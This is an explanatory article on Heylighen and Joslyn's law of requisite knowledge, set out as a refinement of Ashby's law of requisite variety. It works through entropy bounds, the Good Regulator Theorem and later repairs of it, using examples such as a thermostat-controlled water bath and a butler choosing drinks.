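# The Law of Requisite Knowledge: Heylighen's Refinement of Ashby's Requisite Variety

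## Ashby's law of requisite variety, 1956 to 1958

Under the law of requisite knowledge, a regulator needs both a large enough range of actions and knowledge of which action counters which disturbance. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn set it out in the 1990s as an addition to W. Ross Ashby's 1956 law of requisite variety, which concerns the range of actions.

Ashby was an English psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the last part of his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he asked what is common to all regulators, such as a refrigerator, an automatic pilot or the reflex that lifts a foot off a sharp stone. He also asked whether anything limits how well they can work.

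One of Ashby's examples is a water bath with a thermostat, meant to stay between 36 and 37°C. The disturbances, D, are cold draughts, added cold water and cold objects dropped into the bath, which would all push the temperature out of that range if nothing countered them. The temperature is the essential variable, E, which regulation must keep within acceptable limits. The thermostat and its heater make up the regulator, R, which acts to counter disturbances. R also stands for whatever action the regulator takes.

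Variety is the number of distinguishable states or actions in a set. A heater with the settings off, low and high has a variety of three. The base-2 logarithm of this number, which gives variety in bits, is often more convenient to use, so eight settings have a variety of three bits. Entropy, written H(X), weights variety by probability to give the average uncertainty about X, in bits. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) introduced the measure. Entropy equals variety in bits when all states are equally likely and is lower otherwise.

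Ashby judged a regulator by how little disturbances affect what it regulates. Suppose a buyer tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and then compares their temperature records. The buyer cannot tell from the better bath's record what happened in the room. Similarly, passengers with a good pilot cannot tell from the plane's motion whether it is gusty outside.

### The game

To find the limit, Ashby set regulation aside and described a game between two players, D and R. Both can see the table below. D picks a row, then R, who knows D's choice, picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R's goal is to get an *a*.

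| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every round by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. With other answers, R could also force b every time, or c. In the water bath example, the rows are disturbances, the columns are the regulator's actions and the letters in the cells are temperatures. The table represents the physics, which R cannot change.

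Other tables are less favorable to R, and little can be proved about tables in general. Ashby therefore considered only tables in which no column repeats an outcome. If a column contains the same outcome in several rows, R can keep choosing that column while D switches among those rows, and the outcome stays the same without any skill on R's part.

Suppose a table of this kind has r rows and c columns. R chooses one answer to each row, which marks r cells in all. Each letter appears at most once in a column, so it can fill at most c of the marked cells. The marked cells must therefore contain at least r/c different letters.

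Ashby's worked example has nine rows and three columns, so at least three outcomes must remain. R can get the outcome k in each of the first three rows by choosing a different column each time. Each column contains k only once, so the fourth row must produce a different outcome. Dividing rows by columns (r/c) gives only a lower bound, and with Ashby's arrangement of the letters, R's best choices still leave five outcomes.

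In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator that always makes the same move leaves the outcomes as varied as the disturbances. Two moves can at best halve the number of outcomes, and three can at best cut it to a third. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety". He then extended the law to the tables with repeats that he had excluded, by subtracting a further constant. This constant reappears as the buffering term K in the Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*.

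### The entropy form

Counting gives every disturbance the same weight, but some disturbances to a real water bath occur hourly and others once a year. Section 11/8 of the textbook, which Ashby told readers they could skip, proves the same result for entropies. The proof also uses the conditional entropy H(R|D), the uncertainty that remains about the regulator's action once the disturbance is known. The steps in modern notation are as follows.

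1. H(E) ≥ H(E|R). Learning R's action never raises the average uncertainty about the outcome.
2. H(E|R) = H(D|R). Fixing R's action picks out one column. No outcome repeats there, so the outcome identifies the disturbance and the disturbance identifies the outcome.
3. H(D|R) = H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). The joint entropy of D and R splits in two ways, as H(D) + H(R|D) and as H(R) + H(D|R), and the two sums must be equal.

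Together they give

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

Ashby's own derivation differs a little. He assumed only that H(E|R) is no smaller than H(D|R), and used the rule that a joint entropy never exceeds the sum of its parts. He wrote conditional entropies with a subscript, so H(R|D) is his H_D(R), and in the 1956 printing the derivation ends with H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R). The later electronic text of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* misprints H_D(R) as H_D(E). The error is clear from the next sentences, where Ashby explains that the lower bound is smallest when H_D(R) is zero, "when R is a determinate function of D". Only then does the formula reduce to H(D) − H(R), the counterpart of the version with counts. The misprint matters because the later law of requisite knowledge depends on H(R|D).

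In the three-row game, if D picks rows at random, H(D) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Comparing three ways for R to play shows what the term does.

| How R plays | H(R) | H(R given D) | Floor on H(E) | Actual H(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the row and gives the winning answer | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannot tell row 2 from row 3, and tosses a coin between α and γ on those rows | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
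| Picks a column at random | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

R uses the same three moves equally often in every case, but in the last case they do no good. R can lower H(E) below H(D) by at most H(R) − H(R|D). *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out that this difference is the mutual information between regulator and disturbance, I(D;R), which is the number of bits the two share. The bound is then H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

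Entropy measures how much the outcome varies, not whether it is the right one. A player who forces the losing outcome b in every round reduces H(E) to zero but loses every game.

### Where the knowledge comes in

Ashby's law concerns both the size of R's repertoire and R's ability to choose well from it. Under his rules, D moves first and R knows the move before answering. When Ashby excludes tables with repeats, he remarks that R must now choose on "full knowledge of D's move". The proof then has R commit to one definite answer for each row, which requires R to tell the rows apart. The version with counts has no term for ignorance because the rules assume that R always knows D's move.

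One of the exercises illustrates the same point with a butler who expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can satisfy any of them if he sees who has arrived before he pours, because sherry suits Mr A and Mr C and gin suits Mrs B. If he has to pour first, no drink in the cellar is sure to suit the guest.

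Ashby illustrated active defence with a fencer without armour, who survives by parrying and so has to watch his opponent closely. He contrasted the fencer with the tortoise, whose shell protects it whether or not it notices a threat.

### The regulator as a channel

Information about the disturbance has to travel from D to R, and R's response has to reach the point where the outcome is determined. Ashby therefore treated R as a communication channel and restated the law as the claim that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel.

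The channel can be too narrow on the way in, as when rain covers a driver's windscreen, or on the way out, as when a ship's rudder sticks. Ashby quantifies both limits in two exercises about a general. The general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, for a total of ten million. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits. He can therefore receive less than 6 percent of the information he would need for complete regulation. Even with perfect intelligence he could not achieve it, because he dictates orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, which comes to 360,000 bits.

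Ashby's law closely resembles a result in communication theory, Shannon's Theorem 10. In Shannon's example, a source sends 1,000 binary digits a second and one in a hundred arrives wrong. An observer who can see both ends sends corrections to the receiver over a separate channel. Shannon calculated that the receiver is missing 81 bits of information a second. He proved that a correction channel of that capacity can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, and that a smaller one cannot. Ashby matched noise to disturbance and the correction channel to the regulator. The message corresponds to the constant outcome a regulator is meant to maintain, so its entropy is zero.

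Ashby did not start from Shannon. In a 1958 paper, reprinted as Ashby (1991), *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, he recalled that the law came out of his work on regulation in biology and that he noticed the connection afterwards. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls the law a restatement of Shannon's Theorem 10, which seems too strong for the version with tables. Shannon proved that a certain capacity is both necessary and sufficient, while Ashby's law establishes only that a certain variety is necessary. In the nine-row table, the law allows R to reduce the outcomes to three, but R cannot get below five.

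### Regulation by error

The thermostat does not fit the rules of the game, because it cannot detect a cold flask until the water begins to cool. Its information about the disturbance, D, comes only through the water temperature, E. Ashby called this an error-controlled regulator, and in the chapter after the one on the law he argued that it can never be perfect.

His informal argument is that such a regulator blocks its own source of information. The better it holds the temperature steady, the less information the temperature carries about the disturbances, and a perfectly steady temperature would carry none. The formal version again uses a table without repeats, but R's move now depends only on the outcome. The outcome therefore determines R's move, which gives the column, and the outcome and column together determine the row. Each disturbance thus produces a different outcome, so R has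 achieved no regulation.

Thermostats still work because real disturbances take time and the errors they cause vary in size. A small drop in temperature is harmless, and it provides the information that lets the heater prevent a large one. Ashby thought this case was so important that he gave it most of the rest of the book. Many regulators respond to both the error and the disturbance that causes it. A person may shiver because their body temperature has fallen, or because they see something that will make them cold.

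### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argued that Ashby's principle is "a limited tautology" rather than a generally applicable law. He said that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and that they may miss options when they design a controller. He accepted it as one of several strategies, useful in certain situations.

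Ashby would have accepted much of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a statement about how letters can be arranged in a rectangular table, and no new device or circuit could overturn it, any more than an invention could let three objects form a square. He also admitted that the law looks trite in simple cases, such as a press photographer who obviously needs twenty camera settings for twenty subjects that differ in distance and exposure. He expected it to be useful in very large systems, where intuition fails.

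The dispute is over how to apply the law, and there Dewhurst has a point. Another of Ashby's tables, in which some outcomes repeat within a column, has five rows and four columns. R can hold the outcome at a against all five rows with just two moves, because a single column gives a in four of them. This is a counterexample to the simple form of the law unless the four rows that share an answer count as one disturbance. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity and the Multi-scale Law of Requisite Variety* (2022) counts this way by definition, treating two states of the environment as different only if they require different behaviour from the system. *What is a Systems Approach?* remarks that the law depends heavily on how disturbances are counted, and that real applications stand or fall with it. Counting this way, though, requires already knowing which action works against which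 disturbance.

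## The law of requisite knowledge, 1992 to 2001

The Principia Cybernetica Project tried to build a complete philosophical world view out of cybernetics, systems theory and the theory of evolution. Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn founded it in 1989, and Francis Heylighen joined them in 1990. They took the name from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had set out foundations for mathematics. Volunteers did most of the work, and from 1993 the project published its results on a website, Principia Cybernetica Web. The site had some 2,000 linked pages by the time Heylighen published a review, *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View* (2000).

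The project needed principles that could play roughly the role axioms play in mathematics. In *Principles of Systems and Cybernetics*, Heylighen and Joslyn (1994) wanted each principle to be simple "almost to the point of being self-evident or tautological", so Dewhurst's complaint about Ashby's law would hardly have worried them. The law of requisite knowledge comes two places below Ashby's in their list of sixteen.

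The law already had its name in 1992, when Heylighen, writing alone, stated it in a sentence in *Principles of Systems and Cybernetics*, argued for it in a paragraph and called it equivalent to Conant and Ashby's Good Regulator Theorem of 1970. He and Joslyn created the web page in August 1993 and last revised it in September 2001, the year they gave the law its own section in their encyclopedia article. Both 2001 texts include a formula for the law, which the 1992 paper lacks. The revised page is probably a merger of the encyclopedia article and the 1992 paper, since it shares most of its wording with the article and ends with sentences from the paper.

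Joslyn made the same argument under another name. Joslyn (1992), *Law of Requisite Constraint*, an unfinished page dated January 1992, contains a sentence about trying out actions blindly that is almost identical to one of Heylighen's. It is unclear from the dates which of them wrote it first.

### Knowledge as a map

In *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn write that a control system must "know" which action to select against a given disturbance. In the simplest case, they represent this knowledge as a one-to-one mapping, f: D → R, from perceived disturbances to the actions that suppress them. The knowledge can also take the form of if-then rules. A thermostat has two such rules, to heat if the temperature is too low and not to heat if it is high enough.

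A thermostat's knowledge lies in how its designer connected the parts, and an organism's lies in its genes or in learned connections between neurons. Knowledge in this broad sense requires no awareness or belief. Heylighen and Joslyn conclude that all life implies knowledge, because all organisms are control systems. This follows from their definition, under which thermostats also have knowledge.

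The rules also have a goal built into them. Heylighen and Joslyn point out in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (2001) that a different goal would require a different action under the same condition. A player of Ashby's game who has memorized the answers that produce *a* does not know how to produce *b* unless he also remembers the table.

Without such a map, they argue, a regulator would have to try actions blindly until one happened to work. If one action in n works against a given disturbance, a random choice has a 1/n chance of being right, which is 10 percent with ten actions and 0.1 percent with a thousand. More variety in the disturbances calls for more variety in the actions, which makes a blind choice less likely to work. A regulator that gains actions must therefore also become more selective in choosing among them.

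Ashby's example of a butler shows how this works and where the argument is slightly incomplete. The butler has three bottles in his cellar. The sherry suits Mr A and Mr C, the gin suits Mrs B, and the whisky suits nobody. Each guest likes only one of the three, so a bottle picked at random suits whoever arrives only one time in three.

The map that pleases every guest assigns two of them the same bottle, so it is not one-to-one. It does not need to be, because the butler only has to tell Mrs B from the two men and can confuse the men without displeasing either. He can also do better than choosing at random without knowing who has arrived. If the three guests are equally likely, always pouring sherry pleases two out of three. Random choice is therefore a rather weak baseline for judging the value of knowledge, since a regulator that cannot see the disturbance may still benefit from knowing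 which disturbances are common.

Heylighen and Joslyn expect real regulators of complex systems to work from "educated guesses" rather than a perfect map. These guesses are probably right but carry no guarantee, so feedback has to correct the errors. How much feedback helps depends on how much harm an error does. Ashby set an exercise about finding a particular card in a shuffled pack of 52. Going through the cards in order takes 26.5 looks on average, while drawing one at random and putting it back each time takes 52. Either method is fine because a wrong card does no harm. For regulators, Heylighen and Joslyn add the condition that feedback must correct errors before they destroy the system.

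### The formula

Both of the 2001 texts measure incomplete knowledge by the conditional entropy H(R|D). Zero stands for complete knowledge. If H(R|D) equals H(R), the disturbance makes no difference to what the regulator does, and Heylighen and Joslyn call this complete ignorance. The law then becomes

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

This is Ashby's entropy bound with one more term, K, for buffering. Buffering absorbs disturbances passively, without any choice of action. Heylighen and Joslyn's examples are an insulated wall, a car's shock absorbers, and a reservoir that evens out rainfall. A buffer can only damp fluctuations, so a wall cannot by itself keep a room warmer than the average temperature outside, no matter how thick it is.

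In Ashby's tables, buffering appears as repeated outcomes within a column. If each outcome occurs k times in every column, K is log k. For example, a water bath might face eight equally likely disturbances, or 3 bits. If insulation makes them indistinguishable in pairs, K is 1 bit, and the heater has to counter only the remaining 2 bits.

Heylighen and Joslyn read three remedies off the formula: more buffering, more variety of action, or less uncertainty about which action to choose. The last two are not really separate. They combine into the mutual information I(D;R), as in Ashby's bound, so the formula shortens to

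H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K

Extra variety helps only if it depends on the disturbance. If a heater gets four fan speeds and selects among them at random, H(R) and H(R|D) both rise by 2 bits, so the bound doesn't change. This version implies Ashby's law, because I(D;R) can never exceed H(R).

This also qualifies some advice on Principia Cybernetica Web's own page about Ashby's law. The page recommends always trying to maximize internal variety, because the disturbances a system may face are unlimited. Under the formula, however, variety gives no protection until something connects it to the disturbances.

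R's knowledge can also be partial. If D picks rows at random in the three-row game, and R gives the right answer 80 percent of the time and each wrong answer 10 percent of the time, H(R|D) is 0.922 bits. R still uses the three columns equally often, so H(R) is 1.585 bits, the same as H(D). The two cancel, leaving a bound of 0.922 bits. The outcome is *a* 80 percent of the time and *b* and *c* 10 percent each, so its entropy is also 0.922 bits, the lowest the bound allows.

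Even occasional errors sharply reduce the mutual information. The player wins four rounds in five, but the mutual information is only 0.663 bits, less than half of the 1.585 bits needed for perfect play.

### How much of it was new

Heylighen and Joslyn credit the formula to Arvid Aulin, who they say extended Ashby's law by adding H(R|D), a term that had "remained implicit in Ashby's non-probabilistic formulation". This is accurate for Ashby's version with counts, but his entropy version includes the term explicitly. The section after the entropy version in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* applies the constant K to the entropies as well.

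All the terms were therefore in print by 1956, within two pages of each other. Ashby wrote out the entropy bound with K only for a regulator whose action the disturbance fully determines, so the complete formula does not appear in one line in his text. Joining the two results takes one substitution, so if Aulin did this, he added little to the mathematics.

Neither of the 2001 texts cites a specific work by Aulin for the formula. Aulin was a Finnish social philosopher whose main interest was hierarchy. *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979) starts from an extension of Ashby's theory, which Aulin then applies to social classes. According to Aulin's law, as given in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Joslyn, 1993), the weaker the available regulators are on average, and the greater their average uncertainty, the more hierarchy is needed for the same result. "Uncertainty" here seems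 to mean H(R|D).

Heylighen and Joslyn explain that one control loop rarely removes all the variation, so a second loop above it can work on what is left, as when a sensor that detects people in a room resets the thermostat. Each extra level also adds noise and delay, so they advise improving a single level as far as possible before adding another. According to the summary in *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy*, Aulin concluded that a society needs less hierarchy as its production per head rises.

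The verbal principle also had a precedent. In the Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Law of Requisite Variety*, Stuart Umpleby and Klaus Krippendorff each give two readings of Ashby's law. The first is the familiar statement about variety. The second is that the available information limits how much "appropriate selection" a regulator can perform, and Krippendorff adds that decisions become arbitrary when there is too little information. This second reading of Ashby's law is very nearly the law of requisite knowledge.

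Heylighen and Joslyn mostly added emphasis. They made a separate law out of a condition that Ashby had built into the rules of his game, and that people who quote "only variety can destroy variety" tend to leave out.

### A definite answer can be the wrong one

A more serious problem than the formula's origins is that H(R|D) measures how definite the regulator's choice is, not whether it is correct.

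In the three-row game, there are six ways to give each row its own column. A player using any of them has H(R|D) = 0 and a mutual information of 1.585 bits, which is complete knowledge by the formula. One of the six players always gets *a* and wins. Another always gets *b* and a third always gets *c*, so both always lose. For the other three, the outcomes vary as much as if R had picked columns at random. The table compares one player of each kind with the player who is right 80 percent of the time.

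| Answers to rows 1, 2, 3 | H(R given D) | I(D;R) | Bound on H(E) | Actual H(E) | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β, α, γ | 0 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 | all |
| α, γ, β | 0 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 | none |
| α, β, γ | 0 | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 | one in three |
| Right answer 80% of the time | 0.922 | 0.663 | 0.922 | 0.922 | four in five |

The player who never wins has more than twice the mutual information of the one who usually wins. This does not contradict the formula, which is only a lower bound on how much the outcomes vary. The problem is calling H(R|D) = 0 "complete knowledge". The butler could pour whisky for everyone, and the result would be perfectly regular, with all three guests dissatisfied.

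Heylighen and Joslyn's encyclopedia article contains an example of the same kind, though they use it for another purpose. They imagine a simple water animal that has to stay at the right temperature, with warmer water above it and colder water below. It can sense "too hot", "too cold" or "just right", and it can go up, go down or do nothing, so there are 3³ = 27 possible sets of rules. In the best one, the animal goes down when too hot, goes up when too cold and otherwise stays put. Two others waste some energy but keep it alive, and the remaining 24 eventually kill it.

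Each of the 27 rule sets assigns a definite action to each perception, so H(R|D) is zero even for the 24 fatal sets. Natural selection eliminates those 24 because animals that follow them die, and competition then favours whichever of the other three uses the least energy. On this account, correctness comes from the environment, which removes bad rule sets without the animal ever seeing a good one. Learning works similarly, except that the rules compete within one animal and a bad rule need not kill it.

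Finding the right map from perceptions to actions gets hard quickly as an animal becomes more complex. Heylighen and Joslyn mention organisms with millions of possible perceptions and thousands of possible actions. With one million perceptions and one thousand actions, there are 10 to the power 3,000,000 possible maps, and picking one takes about ten million bits of information. A trial that shows only success or failure provides at most one bit. Heylighen and Joslyn conclude that the organism must supply most of the solution itself, by reusing parts that already work and using rules of thumb.

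### The bacterium

Heylighen's example of a minimal regulator, taken from the control theorist William Powers, seems at first to need very little knowledge. A bacterium looking for food can only increase or decrease the random variation in its movement. It mostly keeps its course when food is getting more plentiful, and changes course at random when food is getting scarcer or poison stronger. These two actions are enough for it to cope with a complicated environment. Heylighen used the case to argue against the strong form of Ashby's law, in which a regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces.

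Whether the bacterium is a counterexample depends on what counts as an action. It has two settings but can head in many directions, and random turning uses all of them. If R is the setting, the disturbance determines it and H(R|D) is zero. If R is the new direction after a turn, H(R|D) is close to its maximum and the bacterium is almost completely ignorant. Principia Cybernetica Web attributes the bacterium's success to spontaneous loss of variety, "which is precisely what buffering does", but this is an odd explanation for an organism that actively steers.

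Repetition explains it better. If one new direction in four leads somewhere better, a single random turn fails 75 percent of the time, but ten independent turns all fail only about 6 percent of the time. The formula covers one disturbance and one response, so it leaves out what a regulator can achieve by trying again.

The law itself still holds for the bacterium. In the same 1992 paper, Heylighen treats the bacterium as an instance of requisite knowledge, because it has to respond to favourable conditions with less variation and to unfavourable ones with more. This is only one bit of knowledge, but it has to be correct. If the two rules were swapped, the bacterium would hold its course toward poison and turn away whenever it came near food.

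The bacterium also illustrates the project's principle of selective variety: the more configurations a system goes through, the more likely it is that at least one will last. In Heylighen's farming example, a single disease can wipe out a field of genetically identical plants, but some plants in a mixed field will survive, and nobody has to know in advance which ones.

Heylighen saw a tension between requisite variety and requisite knowledge, since more variety makes the right choice harder to find. Considering the consequences of failure resolves much of it. A mixed field can lose some plants to a disease and survive, and a bacterium that turns the wrong way loses only a little time, but an animal facing a predator may get only one attempt. For such cases Heylighen borrowed Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector", meaning an internal mechanism that rejects a bad action before the environment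 eliminates the organism.

Joslyn went further, concluding that a viable system needs enough variety to satisfy Ashby's law but not so much that it lacks the knowledge to use it. The formula does not support an upper limit, because unused or randomly used actions leave the bound unchanged. His case rests on the 1/n argument, so it applies to regulators that choose at random from all their actions, whereas a regulator that knows which action to take loses nothing by having more to choose from.

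### Incomplete knowledge

The principle two places below requisite knowledge on the project's list seems to make it unattainable. *The Principle of Incomplete Knowledge* (Heylighen, 1993) holds that the model in any control system is necessarily incomplete, for reasons that differ greatly in importance. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the finite speed of light make all information slightly imprecise or out of date, but too slightly to make a water bath fail. Herbert Simon's bounded rationality is more relevant, because people who make real decisions never have all the information that the best choice would require. Heylighen also argues that a system cannot represent itself completely, and so cannot fully foresee how its own actions will later disturb it.

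Heylighen's most general argument is that a model must be simpler than what it represents, because otherwise testing actions in the model would take as long as testing them in the world. Strictly, this shows only that the model must run faster. For example, a computer can work through every continuation of a game of noughts and crosses before its opponent moves. The conclusion still seems right for an open environment, because no one can list every disturbance the model would have to include.

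A thermostat can have H(R|D) = 0 even if knowledge is always incomplete, because the measure is relative to a list of disturbances that someone has drawn up, and anything missing from the list does not count as ignorance. Heylighen and Joslyn's map also starts from *perceived* disturbances, while the D in their formula stands for the disturbances themselves. Suppose a player of the three-row game has memorized all the winning answers but misreads the row one time in five, taking it for each of the other two equally often. He scores the same as the player who sees well but remembers the right answer only 80 percent of the time. Although the first player needs glasses and the second needs practice, H(R|D) is 0.922 bits for both.

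A regulator can also perceive correctly, apply a sensible rule and still be wrong, because something it does not sense affects the outcome. In Heylighen and Joslyn's example, a thermostat with an outdoor sensor detects the cold and starts heating early, just as someone in the room turns on the oven. An indoor thermometer would detect this error without any information about ovens, but only after the room has become too warm. Heylighen and Joslyn expect small errors of this kind to accumulate in any system that relies on anticipation alone.

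## The Good Regulator Theorem, and whether the two principles are equivalent

On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn call the Good Regulator Theorem "an equivalent principle" to the law of requisite knowledge, but they do not argue for the equivalence. They also suggest "law of regulatory models" as another name for the law. The two principles are related but not equivalent, and the theorem is much weaker than its title implies.

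Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois, proved the theorem with Ashby in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). They wanted to show that regulation requires making a model. A designer of an airport's traffic control could then start by modeling the traffic without worrying that the work was wasted. Brain scientists would know that the brain, as a regulator for survival, has to model its surroundings.

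### The theorem and its proof

The theorem's setting is close to Ashby's game. The system's state S and the regulator's action R together determine an outcome Z. S corresponds to D in the game, and Z corresponds to E. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. S covers the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss.

Conant and Ashby define an optimal regulator as one that minimizes H(E), the entropy of the outcomes. They preferred entropy to average error because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. Low entropy requires only that outcomes be consistent, so by this measure a hunter who always misses does as well as one who always hits.

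The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state, so its actions are a function of the state, h: S → R.

The main step of the proof shows that a regulator is not optimal if, in the same state, it sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting probability from the outcome that is rarer overall to the more common one makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy. If the two outcomes are equally common, a shift in either direction lowers the entropy.

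In the three-row game, a player might give the winning answer to rows 1 and 2 but toss a coin on row 3 to choose between γ, which wins, and α, which gives *c*. If the rows are equally likely, the outcome is *a* five times in six and *c* once in six, so H(E) is 0.65 bits. Always choosing γ on row 3 reduces H(E) to zero.

An optimal regulator can therefore mix actions only where they lead to the same outcome. Such mixing does not affect H(E), so the regulator can keep one of the actions and drop the others. Doing this in every state leaves a function from S to R.

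The proof assumes that the probabilities of the states stay fixed, that only S and R affect the outcome, and that the regulator can perceive S without error and respond to it directly. To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. They admit that some optimal regulators are not models, but describe these as "unnecessarily complex". *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof therefore doesn't show that every good regulator is a model, as Conant and Ashby's title claims.

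### Where the two principles differ

Both principles lead to a map from events to the regulator's actions. The simplest optimal regulator has H(R|D) = 0, which Heylighen and Joslyn call complete knowledge.

The theorem applies only to regulators that are both optimal and as simple as possible. It doesn't cover a player who is right 80 percent of the time, whereas the law's formula covers every regulator and allows for degrees of ignorance. But the formula gives only a lower bound, which may be impossible to achieve, as in Ashby's nine-row table. The theorem still applies there because it concerns the best regulator the table permits.

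They also treat randomness differently, as a small table shows.

| | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | b | b |
| 2 | b | b | a | a |

Suppose the two rows are equally likely, and R tosses a coin to choose between α and β on row 1 and between γ and δ on row 2. R gets *a* every time, but H(R|D) is 1 bit, so R is partly ignorant by Heylighen and Joslyn's measure. For Conant and Ashby, R is only more complicated than it needs to be. Their description fits better, because I(D;R) is 1 bit, which is all the information R needs to tell the rows apart.

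### One action for every state

People often take the theorem to mean that a good regulator must contain a model of its system. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) fully accepts this reading but denies that such a model would make a machine conscious. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, go further and describe good regulation as a one-to-one relationship between regulator states and system states. Conant and Ashby are partly responsible for this confusion because they call the regulator "isomorphic" with the system in their abstract, although the function in their proof can map many states to the same action.

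The function may even assign the same action to every state. Suppose a cellar has a drain that keeps the floor dry in any weather as long as it is open. The best regulator leaves the drain open. It does not have to detect rain, and its action carries no information about the weather. It still satisfies the theorem, because a constant is a function of the state.

Heylighen and Joslyn's measure gives contradictory results here. H(R|D) is zero, which means complete knowledge, but H(R) is also zero, and H(R|D) = H(R) means complete ignorance. The mutual information I(D;R) is clearer. It is zero, so the regulator has no knowledge of the disturbance.

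Ashby's original law excludes this case because it requires that no column of the table repeat an outcome. Under that condition, a regulator that gets the same outcome in every row must use a different column for each row, so anyone who sees its action can work out the state. Conant and Ashby did not carry the condition over to the theorem. The law's later formula allows repeats but counts them as buffering. In the cellar, buffering covers all of H(D), so the regulator needs no knowledge.

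Neither principle implies the other, so they are not equivalent. The formula does not imply that the best regulator can do without randomness, and the theorem does not quantify how much information regulation requires. The idea that a good regulator must know what it faces is better supported by Ashby's 1956 law, with its condition on repeats, than by the theorem people usually cite for it.

### Wentworth's repair

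Conant and Ashby recognized that the word "model" was hard to define. They considered examples ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map that keeps only the connections, and found no natural point at which things stop being models. They conceded that, by adjusting the definitions, it might seem possible to prove "practically any assertion one likes", including the one in their title.

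Later critics have mostly focused on this point. In a 2016 blog post, the mathematician John Baez doubted that the proof supports the claim in the original paper's title. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) says that a deterministic policy, which might be constant, is not meaningful evidence of a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

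In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) first removed the assumption that the regulator observes S. If it observes only some evidence X, and maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy, its simplest optimal action depends only on the probabilities of the states given X. This still does not require a model inside the regulator, so he changed the problem. In the new version, the regulator observes X and stores a summary, M, before it receives its goal. It must then choose its action using only M and the goal.

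Ashby's butler can illustrate this. Suppose he glimpses a guest at the gate, can remember only a brief note, and finds out later what the host wants him to do. If he only pours drinks, "sherry" or "gin" is enough, and the note doesn't distinguish Mr A from Mr C. If he may also have to announce the guest by name, the note must identify the man. In poor light, it must record how likely the guest is to be each man, because some tasks are worth attempting at 60 percent confidence and others only at 90. He can leave out the guest's umbrella unless it helps to identify him.

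Wentworth's proof needs goals varied enough that any two different probability distributions over S require different actions for at least one goal. Observations that lead to different distributions then need different notes, while observations that lead to the same distribution can share one. The smallest adequate note, M, therefore corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the states given X, which is much closer to what people normally mean by a model.

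The result depends heavily on requiring the smallest possible note. Without that requirement, a butler with a perfect memory could store the whole scene at the gate and work out nothing until he heard his task. The proof also assumes that the regulator acts optimally, and the resulting model describes the state of the system, not how the regulator's actions would affect it.

Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that does cover every good regulator. They count a regulator as good if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states forever. An observer can then always interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the regulator updates consistently as its sensory input changes. The proof covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps. To achieve this generality, the theorem allows beliefs that depend partly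 on the observer's interpretation and may be trivial, as they could be for the open drain.

### What one bit of information buys

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, approached the problem from physics. They compared open-loop control, which acts without observing the system, with closed-loop control, which observes it first. With D for the state before control, E for the state afterwards and R for the controller's action, their theorem is

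H(D) − H(E) ≤ ΔH_open + I(D;R)

where ΔH_open is the most entropy that open-loop control can remove. Each bit of information thus buys at most one further bit of entropy reduction.

Their example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can leave the state alone or flip it. If the states are equally likely, neither action reduces the uncertainty by itself. A controller that sees the state can always produce 0, which removes the full bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, the mutual information is 0.531 bits, and the entropy falls by exactly that amount, to 0.469 bits. A controller that could turn both states into 0 with a single action would need no information, like the regulator of the cellar.

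Rearranged, the theorem is the law's formula in its mutual-information form, with ΔH_open in place of K:

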